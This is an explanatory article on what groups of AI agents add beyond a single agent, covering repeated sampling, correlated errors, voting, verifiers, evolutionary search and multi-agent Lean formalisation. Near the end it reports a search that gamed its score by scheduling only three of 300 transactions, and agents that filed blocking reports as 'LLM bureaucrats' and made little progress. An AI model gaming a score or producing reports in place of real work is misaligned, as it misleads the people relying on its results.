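# Many AI agents on one problem: what numbers add, and how slow feedback and the physical world limit them

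## The two claims and what would count as a new capability

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a program it has just written, reads the result, and chooses again. Developers at first mostly ran one agent on one task, but they now also run hundreds or thousands at once on the same problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of roughly 10,000 agents settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years.

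Suppose a large program crashes now and then, and nobody knows which of its twenty parts is at fault. A developer could give the whole job to one agent, or she could write a controlling program that starts twenty agents, assigns each of them a part, passes on what they find and collects the repairs. The controlling program and the rules it follows are the *orchestration*. Agents read and write text in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. If each agent processes 500,000 tokens, the group uses 10 million. This total is the usual measure of *compute*, the amount of calculation used on the problem. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes from start to finish. If each part takes an hour, twenty agents running at once finish in one hour, while one agent taking the parts in turn needs twenty. The compute is about the same either way. The *verifier* is whatever distinguishes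 a real repair from a bad one, which here is a suite of automatic tests. In other work it is a proof checker or a laboratory measurement.

People make two claims about groups of AI agents working on one problem. The first is that many coordinated agents can solve problems that a single agent cannot. The second is that mathematics and programming advance before robotics because agents in those fields find out sooner whether an attempt succeeded.

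### The claim that numbers add ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual three types of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace summarised them for an online reading group the same year in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. Whatever its speed, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, by the definition on the EA Forum, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on tasks that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the others. For instance,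 a big enough group of ordinary minds might design a better mind.

The best-known phrase for the idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some trained further for particular jobs. In a January 2026 essay he used the phrase again and wrote that such systems were possibly only one to two years away (Fortune, 2026). The picture combines all three of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, and even a single copy with that ability and speed would be formidable, so it gives little help in working out what the numbers contribute.

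*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that people focus on how smart each model will be and overlook advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ". A firm staffed by AI could copy its best engineer, or a whole team whose skills fit together, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. A central model could absorb what every copy learns on the job, whereas a human chief executive gets filtered reports. A successful firm could also copy itself whole, which human companies have never managed. Patel gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and he assumed agents that can do basically anything a person can. He also expected the firm to look like a single intelligence from outside, because its members would share what they know almost perfectly. Better sharing would therefore make the firm less like a group.

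Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a newer and more sweeping version of the claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the vision of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and expect the next leap to be "plural, social". As precedents, they argue that primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy produced systems that outperformed anyone inside them. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. These precedents are real, but they all involve minds that nobody could enlarge, whereas an AI developer can also train a better model.

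Numbers without coordination seem to add very little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They count a group as collectively intelligent when

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ produces alone on problem $x$, and $g$ is what the group produces under an interaction structure $\mathcal{I}$. In words, the group has to beat its best member. The researchers planted agents that passed for ordinary members and posted tasks, from very hard exam questions down to counting in sequence. On the hard questions the network did far worse than individual leading models did alone, and most of the posts that asked only for simple coordination drew no reply at all. MoltBook gave its agents no common task and no reason to answer one another, so the result says nothing against organised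 groups. It does mean that a defender of the claim has to credit the orchestration along with the headcount.

### The reply that numbers buy only speed

Grace also gives the opposing view in her notes. A group can only divide up work that splits into parallel parts, it spends effort on communication, and it cannot finish any single part as quickly as one faster mind, so it seemed to her that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well. In her example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. She allowed a possible exception because groups often bring together different knowledge and approaches, but half withdrew it because one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

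Evidence from current models fits her doubt. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examines DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It finds a much wider spread of personalities and expertise in that reasoning than in the output of models that do not reason this way. Evans and colleagues treat the finding as a sign that thinking is fundamentally social. But it supports the opposite conclusion about as well, because if one model can produce an argument between different perspectives in a single stream of text, the argument does not need separate agents.

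Human history doesn't settle the question. Patel relied on the view that population size is the key input to how fast a society comes up with ideas. A commenter on Grace's notes drew the opposite conclusion, estimating that the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000 while the number of significant advances stayed about the same. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one of them admitted knowing of no evidence that would distinguish between the explanations.

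### The claim about feedback

The other claim is about where agents improve first, whether they work alone or by the thousand. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, summarized it in August 2026 by saying that mathematics and code come first because both exist in written form and are easy to test, while robots have neither advantage. Written work gives a model something to learn from, and a quick test shows whether an attempt succeeded. A robot learning to fold a shirt has no comparable library of past movements to learn from, and each attempt takes as long as it takes to fold a shirt.

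Amodei had made a more general argument in 2024. Economists ask which input to production is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposed asking the same about intelligence, and listed the speed of the outside world and the supply of data among the things that can limit what it achieves. Cells grow only so fast, and particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Many experiments must also be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so a project takes a minimum amount of time regardless of how much intelligence is available.

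Adding agents can produce more ideas without speeding up the experiments needed to test them. A thousand agents can propose a thousand drug candidates overnight, but then they must all wait for the same cell cultures. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with in vitro ones. He also judged that many of the important discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

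### Three tests of "qualitatively new"

Someone who says that a group of agents can do something new may mean any of three things:

- (a) The group is only faster. One agent would reach the same result on a similar total of compute, but later.
- (b) The group wins at equal compute. One agent receives the group's whole token budget and still does worse.
- (c) The group solves what one agent cannot solve at any budget, however many tokens and years it gets.

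Only (c) is a new capability in the strict sense. Parallel computing has standard measures for the speed case. Speedup is the time one worker needs divided by the time the group needs, and efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of workers. If one agent needs twenty hours for a task and twenty agents finish it in one hour, the speedup is 20 and the efficiency is 1. Efficiency is normally lower because workers wait for each other or duplicate work. It occasionally rises above 1, for instance when one worker's discovery lets the others abandon a hopeless search early. In that case, if all the workers run at the same rate, the group uses less total compute than the single worker, which is a gain of type (b).

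The MoltBook inequality is weaker than (b). It compares a group with its best member acting alone but doesn't require equal budgets, so a group could satisfy it just by using a larger budget.

### How one machine can act out many agents

Test (c) is hard to pass because one agent with files to write in can simulate a whole group, much as an ordinary computer runs many programs on one processor by giving each a turn, saving its state and loading the next. The agent reads the notes of agent 1, performs that agent's next step, saves the notes, delivers any messages and moves on to agent 2. After a full round, the files hold what the group would have produced in one step.

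*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) sketches a proof that, in a restricted case, one model can produce transcripts with the same probabilities as a group of separate agents. The single model keeps one conversation and swaps in the right agent's instructions at each turn. The paper represents the group as a graph in which each node is an agent, made up of a model, its instructions and its tools, and the arrows determine who passes what to whom. The proof assumes that all the agents use the same model, that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and that the model picks its words by a fixed rule or from shared random numbers. Under these assumptions, both procedures give the same text to the same model, so the next message has the same distribution, and the same reasoning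 applies to every message after it.

The restricted case also held up fairly well in practice. With the small model GPT-4o mini, one automatically designed workflow scored 53.4% on a set of mathematics problems with separate agents and 54.1% when a single agent played all the parts. On questions that draw on several documents, another workflow's score fell from 72.1 with separate agents to 68.4 with a single agent, but the single agent cost an estimated $0.53, compared with $1.44 for the separate agents. The workflows were small, and extending the result to thousands of agents with private notes, all running at once, goes beyond the proof. Nothing in principle prevents this extension, though it needs a great deal of storage and a rule for ordering simultaneous messages.

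Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion through information theory. Let $C$ be everything a single agent has in front of it, including its own earlier reasoning, and let $M = g(C)$ be the messages that agents in a group would pass on. Whoever holds $C$ can generate $M$ and then apply whatever rule the group would have applied to it. The lowest achievable error rate from the full context therefore cannot be higher than the lowest from the messages:

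$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M).$$

This is a statement about an ideal reader of $C$, and real models are not ideal readers.

If a lone agent can always imitate a group, any real advantage of the group must come from something the imitation leaves out, or from something a lone agent could do but in practice does not. There are four candidates for such an advantage.

The obvious difference between many agents and one is time. If 10,000 agents work for four days, one agent playing each of them in turn needs about 110 years. For most purposes, a problem that takes a century to solve is unsolved, so an advantage that is in theory only speed can determine what gets done at all.

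Separate working memories can also give a group an advantage, because models use long texts unevenly and lose track of details in them. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde{C}$. Their guarantee then no longer holds, because a degraded version of the full context may contain less information about the answer than a few clean messages do. *PACE* (2026) likewise notes that the bound holds only while the token budget is fixed and the single agent's reasoning does not deteriorate over long contexts. It adds that groups can exceed the bound when a task calls for divided contexts or for several outside tools at once.

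The remaining two, diversity and specialisation, depend on how the agents differ. If only their instructions differ, one model can follow each set in turn. If the models themselves differ, or if developers have trained copies further for separate jobs, one model cannot replace them all, as *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* acknowledges. In that paper's small trial of a mixed group on a reading test, agents built on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku together scored 85.5. This was above the 83.1 for the same design method with GPT-4o mini alone, but below the 87.5 for the best workflow that used only Haiku. The mixed design came from an automatic search, though, and a better design might score higher.

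So anyone who applies test (c) has to specify what the single agent may do. If it is confined to one unbroken stretch of text, groups will pass easily, because the text eventually grows too long for the model. If it can keep files, clear its memory and follow the group's plan one step at a time, a group of identical copies cannot pass, though a group of different models still might.

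## Many attempts at one problem, and how the right one is picked

The simplest way to use a thousand agents is to give them all the same problem, let them work without contact, and keep an answer that turns out right. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, however the others go. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

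$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, an agent that tries once will almost always fail. The chance of at least one success is about 63% with 1,000 independent attempts and over 99.99% with 10,000. One agent making the 10,000 attempts in turn would have the same chance, so dividing them among many agents only saves time.

### What repeated attempts achieve

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let several open models try each problem up to 10,000 times. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, the coverage of the tiny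 model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with the stronger GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

Coverage rose more slowly than the formula seems to predict, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why. The failure rate on each mathematics problem did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems fell much more slowly because a few problems had a tiny $p$ and stayed unsolved after many attempts. Suppose one problem has $p = 0.1$ and another has $p = 0.0001$. In 100 attempts, the agents almost certainly solve the first and have about a 1% chance of solving the second, so expected coverage is about 50%. Applying the formula to the average $p$, about 0.05, would give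 99.4%.

On some problems $p$ is effectively zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) points out that words drawn at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of attempts. Ten thousand failures on one problem only show that $p$ is probably below about 0.0003. It could be 0.0001, in which case a larger group will solve the problem, or it could be so small that no group ever will.

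Further training can raise or lower $p$. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training that rewarded answers a computer could check, the model could solve some of them, but it had lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines the same tradeoff, in which such training can raise the chance of success on one attempt but lower it over many. The model with the best single-attempt results may therefore be a poor choice for a thousand attempts.

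### Copies that fail together

Suppose a model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula for independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of solving a problem in ten attempts. The true figure is still 10%, because repeated attempts succeed and fail on the same problems.

A correlation $r$ measures how far this goes. It is 0 if one agent's success or failure carries no information about another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For $N$ agents that are each right with probability $p$, the share that is right has variance

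$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr).$$

A group of $N_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent agents would have variance $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, a thousand agents are equivalent to $1000/100.9$, or about 10, independent agents. A million are also equivalent to about 10, since the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$.

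This formula applies to averages and votes. Correlation does much less harm to a search that needs only one success. Suppose the average success rate is 10%, $r$ is 0.1, and success rates vary between problems according to a beta distribution, a standard assumption. A thousand attempts then include at least one right answer on about 99% of problems, compared with 65% for ten independent attempts. Because a right answer is usually among the attempts, correlation mostly hurts methods that choose an answer by counting votes.

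### How much a larger team is worth

In real groups $r$ may itself change with the number of agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, allow for this with a law that has two parameters. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that people achieve less per head as their group grows. They assume that correlation follows $r_N = cN^{-\beta}$, which makes the value of each agent

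$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}.$$

Here $c$ sets the level of correlation and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. If $\beta$ is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective number of agents can never exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as $N^{\beta}/c$, but each new agent adds less. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to the team's size.

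To estimate the parameters, they gave the same questions to teams of 2 to 30 agents and measured how varied the answers were using $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers in bits. This equals 1 when all the agents give the same answer and $N$ when all $N$ answers differ. They then fitted the curve by least squares. They tested the full range of team sizes on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) and ran narrower checks on a larger Qwen model, a reasoning model and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The tasks were 724 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, and 1,017 word problems with numerical answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a curve fitted only to teams of two, three and five predicted the results for larger teams with an average error of 5.5%.

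When copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered independently, $\beta$ was 0 on both multiple-choice sets and $c$ was 0.93 and 0.86, so any number of copies was worth little more than one agent. On the word problems, $c$ was 0.43 and $\beta$ was 0.25, which made thirty copies worth nearly five agents. But most of the variety in those answers came from copies giving different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether agents were right or wrong, the benefit of adding agents had a fixed limit in every condition they fitted.

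They conclude that, of the remedies they tried, only mixing models from different families raises the ceiling. Teams of thirty drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral, whose members also saw one another's answers, had an effective size of 1.34 on the MMLU questions, up from 1.12 for Qwen alone. Effective size rose from 1.79 to 2.25 on the word problems and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA. These gains are real but small for thirty agents. The paper's tables also complicate the conclusion a little, because $c$ fell about as far on GPQA when identical agents revised their answers after reading irrelevant text. The irrelevant text scattered the answers, but changing what the agents read made little difference to how often teams were right.

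These numbers are not a reliable guide to groups of thousands. The agents had no tools, all had the same role, and ran at a low randomness setting, which makes copies more alike. The measure also counts agreement on a right answer as redundancy. The reasoning model had the lowest ceiling ($c = 1.00$) on the MMLU questions, partly because a single copy already answered 87.2% of them correctly.

### Picking by vote

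Voting needs no outside check, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed when adding voters helps. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as voters are added. If $p$ is below one half, that chance falls towards zero. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when $p = 0.6$ and about 2% of the time when $p = 0.4$.

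Correlation between voters removes much of the benefit of adding more. Bertalanič and Fortuna approximate this effect by replacing the number of voters with $N_{\text{eff}}$. With $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.1$, the majority of 101 voters is right about 73% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 voters only about 74%.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. With a model that is right 30% of the time, the right answer will win if the wrong ones scatter widely, but lose if 40% of attempts make the same mistake. Brown and colleagues found that wrong answers didn't scatter nearly enough for rare correct answers to win. On MATH, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in at least one attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy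 from choosing an answer by vote, or with a separate model trained to score answers, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the problem on questions that have no automatic check. The study collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, some of which weighted votes by confidence. None consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level yes/no questions, the models were right 5.7% of the time, where random guessing would get 50%. Condorcet's theorem predicts that when voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

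Different models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and more often when both are accurate. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to pick a letter from A to D after a string of random characters, where no answer could be right, and still found correlations of up to 0.35 between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested fifteen models on legal questions, shows the effect on majority voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

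### Picking by judge

A model can also read the candidates and choose one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared this with voting. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and each method picked one. In the cross-model method, four models from different families, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined which candidate was picked. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method picked a correct answer, for a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), olympiad problems and GPQA.

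| Method | AIME 2024 | Olympiad | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the twelve answers | 36.7 | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| One model scores the candidates | 30.0 | 62.2 | 26.3 |
| Agreement between different models | 56.7 | 72.6 | 35.9 |
| Perfect selection | 56.7 | 79.1 | 53.0 |

The judge did worst in all three columns. When a model judges its own work, the misunderstanding that produced a wrong solution can also make that solution look right. Agreement between different models worked much better, and on AIME it picked out every right answer among the attempts. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point lead over voting is a difference of six problems.

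The form of the answers explains much of the apparent contradiction between Liu's result and the others. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that go wrong for different reasons rarely give the same number, whereas on a yes/no question they must agree because there is only one wrong answer. Liu measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, an error that counting votes cannot detect. This never happened on the AIME problems, but it did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in a broader multiple-choice test.

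### Picking by exact check

In the earlier problem with $p = 0.001$, ten thousand attempts should include about ten right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. A vote fails if any one mistake turns up a few dozen times. A judge that accepts 1% of the wrong answers will pass about 100 of them along with the ten right ones. If the answers are mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify every step by computer, so it accepts the ten right ones and rejects the rest.

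Suppose a test always accepts right answers and accepts wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not affect the chance that an accepted answer is right. With $p = 0.001$ and $f = 0.01$, that chance is 9%, whether the group made a thousand attempts or a billion.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling by taking programs that had passed the ordinary tests and running them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, so many weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers penalized wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many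 attempts are usually hard, and on hard problems a wrong program is more likely to pass before a right one is found.

Tests that reject right answers are common, but they do less damage than tests that accept wrong ones, because further attempts can produce a right answer that passes. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 contest problems through the official tests, which rejected some of the solutions to 35 of the problems.

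### Improving between rounds

Evolutionary search keeps the near misses that independent attempts waste and tries to improve them. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific problems and for improving algorithms (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. Language models then write altered versions of the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best go back into the pool for the next round. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better suggestions. The system also keeps separate populations, or keeps programs that differ in features such as length, so that one early success does not take over the pool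 (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

Working in rounds, each building on the best program so far, can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and an attempt has a 1% chance of making any given one. A fresh attempt has to make all three at once, which happens about once in a million tries. If the score rises with each improvement, a search that builds on its best program needs about 100 tries per improvement, or 300 in all. The gain comes from making the improvements one after another, and running more attempts at once mainly shortens each round.

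In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on most and improved on several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so one call to a language model could set off millions of trials that each took far less computation than the call. On a test problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published result much sooner than runs with two, but needed more model calls in total. In some cases, runs that occasionally used a weaker model did better than runs with only the strongest, perhaps because the weaker one suggested different ideas.

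Newer comparisons suggest that many tasks gain little from the extra rounds. Researchers often give evolution and independent sampling the same number of candidate programs, but a candidate in an evolutionary run uses far more tokens because the model has to read earlier programs first. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, put the ratio at about six to one. They reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks and compared them with independent sampling at equal tokens. Of the 15 combinations of method and task, evolution narrowly lost one and led by 5% or less in 11. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem about spreading out points so that no three form a small triangle. On that problem, editing a good program kept improving the results for a long time. Evolution's scores were still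 rising when the comparison stopped, so longer runs might favour it more. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly found that in four other areas, at least one simple sampling method matched or beat the specialised system on the same budget.

This method depends heavily on the score, which has to reward partial progress and come from a program, since a run needs thousands of evaluations. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best when small changes to a solution moved the score smoothly and sometimes struggled otherwise. A proof checker is ideal for picking a correct proof from many attempts, but it is a poor guide for this method because it rejects a nearly complete proof and nonsense alike. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked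 for many months to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The score must also be hard to cheat, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring attempts will also keep those that exploit flaws in the scoring. In one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues reanalysed, a program had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. The winner scored five times as high as independent sampling because it scheduled only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the lead shrank to 2%.

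## Dividing one problem among agents and keeping the parts consistent

Repeated attempts help only when a single attempt can cover the whole problem. A computer-checked proof of a deep theorem can be millions of lines long, far more than one agent writes in one attempt, so if ten thousand agents all started from the first line, none would finish. The alternative is to give each agent a different part. The group then has to decide what the parts are, track how they depend on one another, and make sure they fit together at the end.

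### From one task to many

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate these steps with a small example in *Prove2Me*, named after their platform on which many agents can write one proof in Lean. The example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which the mathematician Hao Huang proved in 2019. Huang showed that if you keep just over half the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, at least one of them has edges to $\sqrt{n}$ or more of the other kept corners. His proof represents the cube as a matrix, or table of numbers, and rests mainly on three smaller results, called lemmas. One gives the matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe how it behaves. Another limits how much the eigenvalues can change when rows and columns are removed, and the third connects the largest eigenvalue to the number of edges at a corner.

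To split this work, an agent writes an exact statement of each lemma, then a short proof of the main theorem that assumes the lemmas. Chen and colleagues call this short proof a *proof-sketch*. Lean can check it immediately, before anyone has proved the lemmas. Different agents can then prove different lemmas without reading the rest of the project. When the last lemma has a proof, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. An agent that finds a lemma too hard can split it in the same way.

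A *dependency graph* records which statements depend on which others. Each statement is a point, with arrows to the statements its proof uses. The arrows must not form a loop, because a statement would then help to prove itself. An agent looking for work can use the graph to find statements that still need a proof, so it doesn't have to remember the state of the whole project.

Agents share results through a searchable library that holds a plain-language description of every statement, and they are instructed to search it before adding anything new. Merging is simple because each statement and each proof has its own file, and nobody can change a file once the platform has accepted it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with letting all the agents fill gaps in one shared set of files, where one change can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it and agents keep interfering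 with each other's edits.

The parts may still not fit together. Two agents may state the same lemma in incompatible forms, so neither can use the other's proof, or an agent may state a lemma slightly wrongly and break any proof that depends on it. In the Sensitivity project, one agent based a proof sketch on a lemma that another agent then proved false. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. To reduce the risk, the person who starts a project approves the main theorem, the definitions and a list of milestone lemmas before the agents begin. A human has to do this because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the statement means what its author intended.

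### How much time division can save

Some work resists division. One agent usually has to choose the split before the others can start, and someone has to put the results together. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this puts a ceiling on the benefit of adding workers. If $N$ agents can share a fraction $f$ of the work evenly and one agent must do the rest alone, the speedup is

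$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/N}.$$

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours and agents can share 95% of the work. The other five hours can't be divided. Twenty agents finish in 9.75 hours, a hundred in 5.95 hours, and ten thousand in 5.01 hours. The speedup is just under 20 with ten thousand agents, and it can't exceed 20 with any number. A thousandfold speedup from ten thousand agents would require the indivisible share to be below 0.09%.

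Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In a larger job, the share of work that can't be divided may be smaller, since planning a 500-page book doesn't necessarily take ten times as long as planning a 50-page one. But the law also leaves out the work of coordination, which tends to increase with the number of agents.

Dependencies set a limit of their own. If the whole job takes $W$ hours of work and the longest chain of steps that must follow one another takes $D$ hours, then $N$ agents need at least

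$$\max\left(\frac{W}{N},\,D\right)$$

hours. Proof-sketches help because they shorten the chain. Builders can't put a roof on walls that don't exist, but a mathematician can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. Once an agent has written the statements, work on all of them can start together. The price is that agents may spend hours on a theorem that rests on a false lemma.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a large project that ran into these limits. A team from Meta and its academic partners used about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in Lean. The agents shared one codebase. Some wrote statements, some wrote proofs, and two reviewers checked each proposed change, one for its mathematics and one for its code quality. The system completed all 340 target theorems and definitions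 in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000.

The system merged approved changes one at a time from a single queue, which became the bottleneck when many agents were running. By the time a change reached the front, earlier changes had often made it incompatible, and its agent had to repair it and rejoin the queue. Some agents gave up and filed a report of the problem. The system then launched more agents to handle these reports, and they competed for the same queue. The result was worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because adding agents lengthened the part of the work that could not be divided among them.

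The system also lacked a dependency graph, so it kept restarting agents on tasks that had to wait for something else. Because they were blocked, 4,668 runs ended without a proposed change, while 3,490 ended with their work merged. Nearly half of all runs were by reviewers, which had nothing of their own to merge. Gloeckle and colleagues think that better orchestration, including launching agents in dependency order, could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten without a better model.

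Far fewer agents have produced about as much code as the Meta project's 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me, running on two consumer subscriptions, wrote 151,000 lines of Lean from a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days. Earlier in 2026, the computer scientist Josef Urban produced a similar amount of formal topology in about two weeks with a single coding agent. The books and models differ, and lines of code are a poor measure of mathematical content. An "agent" on Prove2Me may also work for days, whereas a run in the Meta project was often short. At most, these figures suggest that the large group finished about twice as fast.

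### How errors spread through a chain

If each step in a chain is right 99% of the time and depends on all the steps before it, the chance that 50 steps are all right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

For 500 steps it is 0.7%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and are never noticed later. Agents in a real group can do better if they catch each other's mistakes, or worse if they repeat them.

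Checking after every step greatly reduces the number of steps agents have to redo. With a perfect check, an agent redoes only the step that failed, so 500 steps take about 505 tries on average. If the only check comes at the end and doesn't show where the mistake is, the group has to redo the whole chain each time it fails, which takes an average of 152 complete chains, or about 76,000 steps. An imperfect check that catches 90% of wrong steps and always accepts right ones still raises the chance that a chain of 50 steps is correct from 61% to 95%.

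In the textbook project, the most damaging errors were in definitions. The book takes five pages to define the Bender–Knuth involution. Two agents defined it separately, and each made a different mistake. When a lemma happened to hold for the faulty definition, other agents proved it, and Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct, though about the wrong object. When a lemma was false for the faulty definition, agents left comments and counterexamples, but none traced the problem to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their instructions made this worse, since they had told agents to concentrate on making progress with proofs and reviewers to protect existing code.

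A simpler object had three definitions in three chapters. All three were correct, so no proof was at risk, but results about one did not directly apply to the others. An attempt to replace them with a shared definition briefly left four. By then, 8,000 lines in one chapter depended on that chapter's definition, so the agents kept it and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

Adding rules did not reliably fix these problems. When Gloeckle and colleagues required agents to document what was blocking them, some became "LLM bureaucrats" that wrote reports on why a distant problem kept them from working. With looser rules, the agents took more initiative but duplicated more code. The researchers stopped the run several times and started separate agents to examine the whole project and set priorities.

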